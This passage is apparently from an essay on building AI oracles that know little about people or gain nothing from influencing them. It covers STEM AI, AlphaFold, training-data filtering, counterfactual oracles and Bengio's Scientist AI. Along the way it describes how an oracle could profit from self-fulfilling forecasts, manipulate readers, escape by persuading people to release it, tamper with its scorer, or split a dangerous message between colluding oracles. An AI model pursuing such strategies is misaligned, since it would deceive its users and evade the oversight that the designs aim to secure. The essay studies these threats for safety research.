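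Suppose an analyst types "show me last quarter's top customers". The system has a language model write many SQL queries that the analyst might mean. It groups those that do the same thing, since the analyst doesn't care how a query is written, and looks for features that distinguish the groups. It then asks the analyst about the feature that should reduce uncertainty the most, discards the queries that the answer rules out, and repeats the process.

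Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives equal probability to "top" meaning highest spending or most orders, and 90% probability to "quarter" meaning a calendar quarter rather than a financial one. Asking about "top" would yield an average of one bit of information, compared with about 0.47 bits for "quarter", so the system asks about "top" first.

The calculation behind this is the same use of Bayes' rule as in the café model, with one addition. If *m* is a reading, *u* is what the user typed, and *v* stands for the user's answers so far, then

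*P*(*m* | *u*, *v*) ∝ *P*(*m*) × *P*(*u* | *m*) × [1 if *m* agrees with every answer in *v*, otherwise 0]

The first two factors are the system's guess about the user. If the system keeps asking questions until one reading is left, those factors affect only the order of the questions, and the user's answers determine the result. A poor model of the user then takes more of the user's time but doesn't produce a wrong query. The system therefore has to know less about the person.

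The guess still matters in two places. First, the system can't recover a reading that its list leaves out, as with the purposes in the café model, and the list depends on a language model's knowledge of what people tend to mean. Second, the system has to stop asking questions at some point. If the company always uses its financial year but the system is 90% sure that it doesn't, the system may never ask.

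In a small study with twelve participants, the tool helped people notice readings they hadn't thought of and efficiently reach the one they wanted. Chan and colleagues also cite an older collection of 2,459 conversations in which users asked human SQL experts for queries. In 31.9% of them, at least one instruction needed clarifying. The experts understood people as well as anyone does and still couldn't always tell what users meant, so a good model of people doesn't remove the need for clarifying questions either.

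A machine with no model of humans could do part of the job of asking useful questions, because finding a case on which two formal queries disagree is itself a formal task. For the two versions of Fermat's theorem, it could show the user the case a = b = c = 0 and ask whether that case should count. It could run two database queries and show the customers who appear in only one list. The user could answer without reading Lean or SQL.

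Two complicated statements can differ in endlessly many ways, most of which nobody cares about. A user who is asked about the treatment of zero in forty places will start clicking "yes" without considering each question. To pick the few differences worth asking about, the machine needs a model of what matters to people. Choosing the questions also gives it some influence, since most users won't think of a reading that it never mentions. So asking questions can remove most of the need to model the particular questioner, but much less of the need to model people in general.

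### Formal questions about the physical world

A computer program is a formal object, so a theorem can describe exactly what it does. But people still leave things out when they say what they want a program to do. The plain requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, compares this requirement with a Lean theorem that de Moura presented in May, which covers only inputs smaller than 1 GiB (roughly a billion bytes). That limit may be sensible, but a user who heard only that the program "is proved correct" could compress a larger file, such as a long film, and wrongly assume that the theorem covered it.

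Questions about the physical world also require a mathematical model and a formal definition of what is being asked. Suppose the operators of a power grid want to know whether an AI's plan for running it is safe. Someone has to model the grid and define harm. A proof can then show that the plan causes no harm, under that definition, in the modelled grid. If the model leaves out ice on the power lines, the proof can still be valid even though ice could bring down the real lines.

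The Safeguarded AI programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024, aimed to make this kind of guarantee practical. Its original design combined a formal model of the relevant part of the world, a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, and an AI whose proposals would come with proofs that a simple checker could verify. This resembles Alice's box, except that the people outside receive a plan as well as a single bit, and they intend to carry out the plan.

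Writing the specification still requires knowledge of people. The operators might begin by requiring the grid's frequency to stay within half a hertz of its target. A plan that cuts off a town whenever demand rises meets this requirement. They add that no customer may lose power for more than an hour, and the next plan cuts off each district for 59 minutes at a time. Someone then remembers the patients who depend on ventilators at home. Each correction adds a fact about what people need. Shah's counting argument implies that these facts have to come from somewhere, and here the operators have to supply them all.

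An AI with a good model of humans could point out what the operators had forgotten to specify. A prover without one can only return plans that satisfy the specification, so the operators have to spot what is wrong with each plan themselves. Anyone reading a plan would notice a blackout across a whole town, but the operators are less likely to catch a problem with the ventilators, because they have to think of them first. They may discover their omission only after the plan has killed someone, whereas a mathematician who misstates a theorem can restate it the next day.

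## Answerers confined to science and engineering

Some scientific questions are exact from the start, unlike the vague wish that the power grid's operators had to turn into exact terms. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists write the chain as a string of letters. A machine that predicts the shape of the folded chain can start from that string, without working out why anyone typed it. A domain-restricted answerer, which answers questions in only one field, might therefore be very useful while knowing almost nothing about people.

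### Hubinger's STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, extends this idea to technical subjects in general. In his design, STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), the builders train a model only on abstract problems from these subjects. They also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger's reason, taken from Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people.

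He judges all eleven proposals by the same four criteria. Outer alignment is whether we would like a model that pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training will produce a model that pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is whether the method costs little enough that a leading team could use it without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

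STEM AI probably fails the first test. Hubinger expects that the best possible solver of technical problems would come into conflict with people, because some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. For example, acquiring more computers would help it prove more theorems, but people are using those computers for other things. The proposal therefore depends on preventing such a solver from arising in practice.

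Confining a model to technical subjects isn't quite enough, because it could build a second model that isn't confined to them. Designing a better learning algorithm, for example, is a purely technical task, but engineers who then run the algorithm on text from the internet get a system that learns about people. Hubinger sees two ways to deal with this. Builders could try to stop the model from doing any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could allow the search but make sure that it is "myopic", meaning that the model selects each output by a fixed standard, regardless of the output's consequences. He hopes that either would be easier in a model that doesn't represent humans, since representing agents may make a model more likely to become an agent itself.

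In 2020 he thought the competitiveness of STEM AI depended a lot on whether technical problems would be harder for machine learning than language was. He was more worried about how much a system confined to such problems could do. But he thought STEM AI might be perfectly acceptable if people want advanced AI mainly for new materials and cures.

Hubinger writes that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that can't help align the next AI, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans, which includes not thinking about how to align an AI with them. It could even make matters worse by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no more likely to be safe.

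A STEM AI could still help with some alignment research, because part of it is mathematics and people could give the AI theorems about learning algorithms that don't mention humans. As with Alice's prover, someone would first have to think of the right theorem. Hubinger also suggests whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, as a technical project that might help with alignment, though he is very unsure that it would. But a working emulation of a person would be about the most detailed human model anyone could build. By designing one, the STEM AI would produce just the kind of second system that makes restricting its own thoughts insufficient.

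### What goes into AlphaFold and what comes out

The best-known domain-restricted answerer is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind began developing in 2018 to predict the shapes of proteins. It learned from amino acid sequences and from structures that laboratories had already determined, according to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. A user enters a sequence and gets back a three-dimensional structure with a confidence score for each part. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs.

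Two biologists can enter the same sequence into AlphaFold for opposite reasons, one hoping to block the protein and the other to make more of it, and the same structure serves both. Unlike the barista, AlphaFold doesn't need to consider the user's purpose, because its best reply depends on physics rather than on that purpose. For questions like this, step 1 of the dilemma is harmless because the literal and intended readings are the same.

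AlphaFold's training compared its output with measured structures, so it also didn't reward predictions for looking good to a reader. In 2020 AlphaFold far outperformed the other entrants in CASP, a blind test that compares predictions with structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. This test is close to the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, because the result doesn't depend on what a judge finds convincing.

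A system that knows nothing about biologists can still mislead them by accident. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2 drew them as a distinctive ribbon that users learned to distrust. AlphaFold 3 occasionally draws a tidy helix there instead, according to *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, part of a course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). A user who ignores the low confidence score may take the helix for a real feature. This isn't manipulation in the sense defined earlier, since the helix serves no aim of the system's.

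### What the biologist still has to work out

A protein's sequence may not fully specify a biologist's question, because many proteins change shape as they work and she may want one shape in particular. Proteins called E3 ubiquitin ligases, for example, are open when nothing is attached to them and closed when a suitable molecule binds, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review, gives a similar example from the enzyme adenylate kinase, for which AlphaFold finds the closed state and misses the open one that the enzyme also needs. Users can vary the inputs and run the system again, but EMBL-EBI warns that this may not produce the missing shape. A biologist who wants the open shape therefore has to know enough to notice that AlphaFold has predicted the closed one.

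Drug designers run into this often. Some cancer proteins, such as KRAS, long seemed impossible to target because they have no obvious pocket for a drug until something binds to them. *The fusion of artificial intelligence and omics* compares AlphaFold 3's output to a picture of a hand closed around a ball, when designers need a film of the hand closing. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that AlphaFold also has limited ability to handle proteins in cell membranes, which about half of today's drugs target, and the chemical changes that cells make to proteins after building them. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 gets the handedness of small molecules wrong in 4.4% of cases, which can matter a great deal because a molecule and its mirror image may act differently in the body.

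These gaps are in predicting physical facts, and better specialist systems can close them without learning anything about people. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together in cases unlike those the system learned from. In May, Biohub (2026) released models that predict structures and design new proteins that bind to chosen targets. In the laboratory, some of the designs bound about as tightly as a medicine needs to.

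The core of Biohub's release is a language model in the technical sense, but it was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Chat assistants learn by much the same broad method, and they learn about people because people wrote their training text. A builder who wants a machine with no knowledge of people therefore needs data that people don't appear in, but may not need a new kind of learning.

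AlphaFold also has no input for asking which protein is worth studying, or whether blocking it would do a patient more good than harm. Even predicting whether changing one amino acid in a protein causes disease, a question close to AlphaFold's work, needs a separate system, AlphaMissense, which EMBL-EBI describes in the same course. AlphaMissense combines what AlphaFold has learned about protein structure with data on how common each variant is among humans. Those data are about people's genes, and would be hard to use to flatter or frighten anyone.

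### Questions that fall outside

Medical advice is the most obvious loss when an answerer is confined to science and engineering. A specialist system could predict what a tablet does to blood pressure, but whether a particular patient should take it depends on whether she will remember it every morning and how she weighs a longer life against feeling sick. Policy questions are also excluded because, as the 2012 paper on oracles noted, their answers depend on how people behave.

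Many questions that sound technical are partly about behaviour. Suppose a health ministry asks which of two vaccines is better. An injection prevents 95% of infections in those who receive it, and a nasal spray prevents 80% (these numbers are invented). A system that knows only biology would recommend the injection. But if half the population would accept the injection and three quarters would accept the spray, the injection protects 47.5% of people and the spray protects 60%.

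The ministry could solve this by supplying the two acceptance rates itself. A domain-restricted answerer can use a number about people without having a theory of them, and many mixed questions can be split this way, with people supplying the human part. The split fails when the human part changes with the answer. If the system then designs a third vaccine that needs four doses, it has no figure for how many people would return for the fourth. A system with some knowledge of people would detect the problem, but this one would recommend the four doses and the ministry would have to catch the mistake, much as the grid's operators had to think of the ventilators.

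The strict version of STEM AI also excludes explanation. AlphaFold returns the positions of atoms and leaves the interpretation to the user, which is fine for a structural biologist. But a minister who wants to know why the spray is better needs an explanation that fits what he already knows, and a system has to model him to provide one. The strict version is therefore an oracle for experts and for people who can afford to employ them.

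### How a technical task reveals its purpose

The boundary around technical subjects is also hard to draw. A chemist might ask for a molecule that survives stomach acid, causes no drowsiness and works for 24 hours. From this, a system could infer that its users swallow it, need to stay alert and would rather not take it twice a day. *Thoughts on Human Models* mentions research by Shah and others on inferring what people want from the state they have left the world in. For instance, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy corridor suggests that people have taken care to walk round it.

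Facts like these accumulate, but most concern bodies and rough preferences. Knowing that patients prefer one tablet a day doesn't much help a system deceive the chemist.

Scientific writing is a more worrying source. Scientists writing a paper choose which result to lead with, play down the weak one, and answer objections they expect from referees. A system trained on millions of papers would learn a lot about what makes an expert believe a claim, which is exactly what an oracle would need to know to mislead experts. Hubinger avoids much of this by specifying abstract problems. But much of what scientists know exists only in papers, including most of what they know about why experiments fail. Builders therefore have to choose between a system that knows the literature and one that knows little about the people who wrote it.

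A similar problem arises in engineering. Someone who asks for a faster computer chip wants one that existing factories can make at a price customers will pay. A system limited to semiconductor physics might return a technically excellent design that needs machines nobody owns. The engineer could add the missing constraints one at a time, but each would give the system more information about the economy.

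### Filtering people out of the training data

AlphaFold's builders didn't have to remove information about people from its training data, because amino acid sequences contain none. Builders of a system that reads English have to start with text that people wrote and remove that information. Recent research suggests that filtering training data works surprisingly well for some topics.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of test about the removed material, and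 the researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or common sense. An attacker could train the finished model on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material without fully restoring what the filter had kept out.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried the harder task of removing medicine while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens so that they didn't have to discard a whole document because of one medical sentence. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology and no worse at subjects less related to medicine.

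Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model would need about one 7,000th of the computation they had used for the token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, at least over the range they tested. Filtering was also harder to undo than deletion after training. When they applied a leading method for making an unfiltered model forget medicine and then taught it the subject again, it needed about a thirteenth of the text that the token-filtered model needed.

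Anthropic scored documents for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and likewise found no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose. A builder can trade safety against usefulness by making the threshold stricter or looser.

So filtering out narrow technical subjects does a model little harm. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to do the same with psychology or social knowledge. The nearest case is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests whether models trained on text about misbehaving AIs come to behave like them. Its filter removed text about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the main training data. The true share is probably smaller, because lists of terms also catch many unrelated documents, and text about people is much more common than text about AI.

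Filtering is likely to work much worse for knowledge about people than for knowledge about pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that come from a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Knowledge of how to sway people seems to be a mixture of the two. A filter could find the psychology textbooks that name biases and describe experiments. But people also flatter, bargain and plead throughout novels, emails and online arguments, and they hardly ever name what they are doing.

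Suppose a filter catches 99% of the text on its topic in a training set of 10 trillion tokens (again with invented numbers). If the topic is a branch of virology that takes up 10 billion tokens, 100 million get through, a third of what the attacker in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used. If the topic is human behaviour and it takes up half the training set, 50 billion get through, more than 160 times what that attacker used. Filtering out human behaviour would also remove about half the training data, and the experiments that found little or no loss of other abilities removed far less.

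Models can also learn from small amounts of incidental text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted French phrases. A scientific corpus likewise contains many passing signs of human psychology, such as the word "surprisingly" and acknowledgements that thank a patient spouse.

Filtering might not be the best method for a topic with such unclear boundaries. *DETER* (2026), which uses filtering as its main comparison, notes that a rival method can do better when the labels are unreliable. The rival method steers a topic into a reserved part of the model, which the builders can then remove. They would still need to identify roughly which text is about people, and nearly all human writing is.

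Even a perfect filter controls only what a model knows before someone talks to it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. What a user types to an oracle can inform it in the same way as those passages. A user who explains that she is frightened, distrusts her doctor and has to decide by Friday has given the oracle a small model of herself. A filtered oracle would still have these facts, though it would probably make less use of them than a chat assistant would.

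Other researchers are adding what a STEM AI would leave out. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes models with extra training in human psychology, including deference to authority and the urge to return a favour, so that they can play characters and simulate people more faithfully. Its ethical statement warns that such a model has a "heightened capacity for social engineering" and advises against using it for political messaging or automated negotiation. The builders give no measurement to support this warning, but it agrees with step 3 of the dilemma.

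### Are the specialists good enough?

If specialists fell far behind general models in science, few people would accept the restriction, however much safer it was. In 2026, whether specialists are that far behind depends on the field.

Specialised models still have the advantage on proteins, as the systems from Isomorphic Labs and Biohub suggest. DeepMind's decision to dissolve the AlphaFold team, which became public in the summer, is weak evidence against this, even though John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, a maker of general models. Randolph reports that many of the team's members had moved to other projects more than a year earlier, some of them to Isomorphic Labs, and that researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of the work. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told her that the breakup was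 "not surprising", since DeepMind had done what it set out to do.

Moult also said that DeepMind picked the problem because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. The problem also came with a large stock of measured answers. Few scientific questions have both of these advantages. The question "Why did this experiment fail?" has neither, and a system that can read the laboratory's notes, search the literature and write code to reanalyse the data is obviously better placed to answer it.

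Mathematics, by contrast, has favoured general models, although it ought to suit a STEM AI better than any other subject. Its problems are abstract, proof checkers also give a clear test of success, and a system could in principle learn it without reading about people. Specialised provers have solved some open problems, but Levent Alpöge used Claude, a model that learned from general human text, to find his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. This isn't a controlled comparison, because companies spend far more on general models than anyone spends on a prover. But it suggests that knowing about other subjects is no great handicap in mathematics and may well help. A company trying to build the best AI mathematician currently has little reason to keep it ignorant of people.

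A biologist can also use a general model and a specialised one together. She describes her problem in English to the general model, which picks a protein, runs a structure predictor on it and explains the result. This resembles the pairing of oracle and interpreter that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom rejected in 2012, though here the interpreter is the more capable system outside protein structure. The biologist can inspect the predicted structure herself, look at the confidence scores and test the prediction in the laboratory. But the general model chooses the protein and gives her the reasons for the choice, and it was trained on a great deal of text about people.

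## Answerers that may model people but gain nothing from influencing them

The general model that picks the biologist's protein contains a lot of information about people. Its builders could accept that and work on its incentives instead. In the tablet example, the helpful answerer and the seller had the same model of the customer, but only the seller gained from a sale. An answerer that gains nothing from the effects of its answers could predict exactly which words would steer someone and still have no reason to choose them.

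Removing an oracle's stake in influencing people is difficult because the obvious way to reward a forecaster, which is to reward accuracy, creates such a stake. Suppose depositors consult an oracle about their bank (the numbers are invented). If nobody reads a forecast, the bank has a 10% chance of failing this month, and a forecast of 10% doesn't change anyone's plans. If depositors read a forecast of 99%, they withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99% chance of failing. Either forecast is accurate once people have read it.

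A common penalty for forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The average penalty is 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% and about 0.01 for an accurate forecast of 99%. Training that minimises this penalty favours an oracle that causes the bank run, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than an ordinary month.

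### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way round this, which they call the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. If no erasure happens, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

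reward = 1_E · *S*(answer, outcome)

where 1_E equals 1 if the erasure *E* happens and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really expects. The squared penalty with a minus sign in front is one such rule.

Suppose the device erases one answer in a hundred. In the other 99 cases, depositors read the forecast and the oracle scores zero whether or not the bank fails. When an answer is erased, nobody reads it, so the bank's chance of failing is 10% whatever the oracle wrote. The average penalty in that case is 0.09 for "10%" and 0.88 for "99%". Averaged over all hundred cases, the penalties are 0.0009 and 0.0088, so the oracle does better with "10%". Causing a bank run doesn't improve its score, because a forecast can cause a run only when depositors read it, and the oracle always scores zero in those cases.

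Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would get people to release it, and escaping would normally earn the highest possible reward. Under the new rule, escaping earns nothing either, since people have to read the message before they release the oracle. The protection fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scorer. It also fails if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's score would then depend on a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

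The drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer. To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 once that forecast was published. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody saw, but not for the published ones.

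For a warning, the right forecast is one of what will happen if nobody reads it. A town wants to know how many people a flood will drown if nobody warns them, so that it can warn them. An investor deciding whether to buy shares after a forecast comes out needs one that includes the effect of people reading it.

### Questions that a machine can mark

The scorer has to work without a person reading the answer, so someone must define the outcome completely in advance, in terms a machine can check. "Will this treatment work?" qualifies only if, after an erasure, doctors still give the treatment and the machine records what happens. They would have to give it without knowing whether the oracle expected it to kill the patient. The finance ministry could ask about its sales tax only if it was willing to raise the tax without seeing the answer. A request for an explanation doesn't qualify, because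 an explanation is useful only if someone reads it.

People do all the interpreting. Someone must decide whether a bank that the government rescues has "failed", and the oracle will forecast failure as the rule defines it, even if depositors wanted to know something else. This is the problem of faithful formalisation again, except that people must specify an outcome rather than a theorem. The oracle may have an excellent model of people, but it uses that model to predict events, not to work out what the question meant.

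It also learns slowly, because it learns only from the erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about 50,000 questions to get 500 graded answers. A forecast about the next ten years also takes ten years to grade.

The same paper describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which gets its reward for answers that people do read but must choose them from a short list that people already consider safe. It can still gain by influencing people, but the short list gives it few ways to do so. If people ask which share will rise most, it may name one that investors will then bid up, so the design suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. People must also settle each reward before they ask the next question. Suppose they consider 5-bit answers safe and get a 10-bit answer by asking two oracles for 5 bits each. If the rewards depend on the whole answer, each oracle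 could supply half of a dangerous message.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can work out the intended reading. People might give it a list of research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed. They fund its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice seems to them. Nobody has to define success, because a capable oracle can infer what the judges are looking for. But the oracle is then choosing what they will approve of, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant warned about with the transit system.

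### Learning from what people say without repeating it

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants an answerer that understands ordinary language and gets no reward for the effects of its answers. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of his design, Scientist AI.

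The core of the design is a Predictor, *Q*. It takes a true-or-false statement *y* and a context *x*, and it returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), the probability that *y* is true given *x*. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 gets a probability of 0.05. Training pushes *Q* towards

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

*P*₀ is a starting distribution over possible causal models of the world. It gives more weight to models with short descriptions. *D*ₙ is the training data, and *P*ₙ is what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing those data. Nobody can calculate *P*ₙ exactly, so a neural network approximates it.

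People wrote most of the data, and people make mistakes and lie. So before training, a program marks measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It marks everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. For example, a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. In the training data, this becomes the true record that the page made that claim in 2025. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true record that somebody said it.

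The Predictor then has to account for these records. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might explain why someone said something. If the person claimed *x*, the proposals must include "*x* is true", and the Predictor must assign that statement a probability.

Suppose a tunnel has an even chance of being dry (the numbers are again invented). The contractor wants to be paid, so he reports "dry" 95% of the time when it is dry and 90% of the time when it isn't. An inspector is right 90% of the time. The contractor has reported "dry" and the inspector has reported "wet". By Bayes' rule, the statement "the tunnel is dry" now has a probability of about 10%, while "the contractor would say that the tunnel is dry" has a probability of about 90%. A user can ask for either number. The marking is meant to distinguish them, because Christiano worried that an AI would give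 the human's answer when asked for the truth.

The Predictor needs a good model of contractors to give the contractor's word so little weight. It learns about motives, loyalties and lies from nearly everything people write, so the design is not meant to keep it ignorant of them.

### Training that ignores what the answers do

The paper uses a rule about training to remove anything a Predictor could gain from influencing people. The objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep may not reward or select a Predictor for the actual or predicted effects of its answers. A company that tried three Predictors on its customers and kept the most popular one would break this rule, even if it changed no weights. Observations made after release may enter the data for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

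Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that earlier work on oracles assumed builders would reward an oracle for the accuracy of its future predictions. Such an oracle could gain by lying now to get more computers later, or by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor's training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of past records, which its answers can't change.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, which they call consequence-invariance, and illustrate it with a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't prevent the Predictor from steering the counter. To bring the counter to +5, it could publish 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever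 it is above.

Consequence-invariance rules this out. Swapping up and down leaves the example unchanged, so the forecasts must be mirror images. If the Predictor gives a 75% chance of moving up at −3, it must give a 25% chance of moving up at +3, which pushes the counter away from +5. A pull towards zero is still possible, because zero is its own mirror image.

The paper concedes this gap and adds that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which it doesn't analyse. A bank's survival and its collapse aren't obviously symmetric, so it is hard to say how much the condition would help the depositors. The condition also applies to the training process, not to every Predictor it produces, since a partly trained one will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

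### When either answer would come true

The Predictor treats the release of an answer as an event that can have effects. The system can therefore look for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

Here "do" means that the system causes the release rather than merely observing it. For the bank, both 10% and 99% satisfy the equation. For the company that would have earned 6, the same idea gives 10.5. Bengio's example is an election in which voters trust the AI so much that they back whichever candidate it names.

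The "scaffold", not the Predictor, chooses between such answers. It is the surrounding code that puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to release. It must use explicit criteria that people can audit, and it may prefer the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. For the bank, it would publish 10%. So the system does select an answer by its effects, but in readable code rather than in the weights of a trained network.

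This seems fine for a bank, but much less so for an election. If any candidate would win once the system named them, the rule for choosing which one to name would decide who governs. Refusing to answer looks like the only acceptable policy, and the scaffold can also refuse.

### The guardrail

Before it releases an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event *H* is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if nothing does. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of *H* by a set threshold or more, the system returns "noprediction" instead. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that.)

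In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm. LawZero gives no figure for the risk of harm if the system does not answer. If that risk were 1%, releasing the estimate would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would withhold it.

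The rule assumes that silence is the cautious option, but someone who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together and gets no answer may take both. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. They also set a second limit for the system's whole period of use, because several answers that each fall just below the threshold could add up to a large risk.

People have to define *H*. After presenting the design in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) told a listener that this definition should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. If a drug company defined *H* to include customers abandoning its tablet, the guardrail would withhold the warning about other medicines, although the system would not distort the probabilities it did release. The system would then serve the company's interests, as the tablet seller does, even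 though its Predictor was disinterested. The safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, so the customers would depend on someone auditing the code.

### What the theorem bounds

Training that never rewards manipulation could still produce, by accident, a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the wrong places. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability of this. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. At every stage of training,

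*P*(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

The paper defines the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest of these fractions. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

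The proof is a few lines long because it only averages over the bands. It assumes that a finite *C*_bad exists and that training never reaches a set of Predictors that had zero probability under random initialisation. The bound is useful only if both factors are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. The bound also measures danger by what the ideal reasoner would believe, so it misses any hazard that the data don't reveal.

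The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A network that had learned one wrong rule, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", might make all 10,000 errors together. If 1% of networks had learned that rule, the fraction would be at least 1%. An appendix acknowledges the related weakness that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training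 loss.

The absence of a reward for some outcome doesn't guarantee a small *C*_bad. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared a dangerous Predictor to a winning strategy in the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play finds a winning line with probability 10^−200. But a network trained only to predict expert players' moves would win far more often, without ever being rewarded for winning. Marking the data also matters here, because it is supposed to stop the Predictor from imitating the scheming people described there.

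Researchers could test the claim by searching for dangerous Predictors within a band. Finding many would refute a small *R*_shell, though finding none wouldn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt their assumption about *C*_bad. With ever more computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, and the system is then safe if a guardrail run by the ideal reasoner would be safe. This result doesn't apply to partly trained Predictors, which all real ones will be.

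According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agents built on top of it. The Predictor could therefore still get one bit wrong about a reactor design, the problem that limited the value of very short answers.

### How a sentence gets its meaning

An honest probability helps only if the Predictor interprets the statement the same way as the person asking. The paper's formal model assigns a true-or-false variable to each of a set of statements, each describing a definite property of the world, but its definitions don't establish that "the tunnel is dry" is about water.

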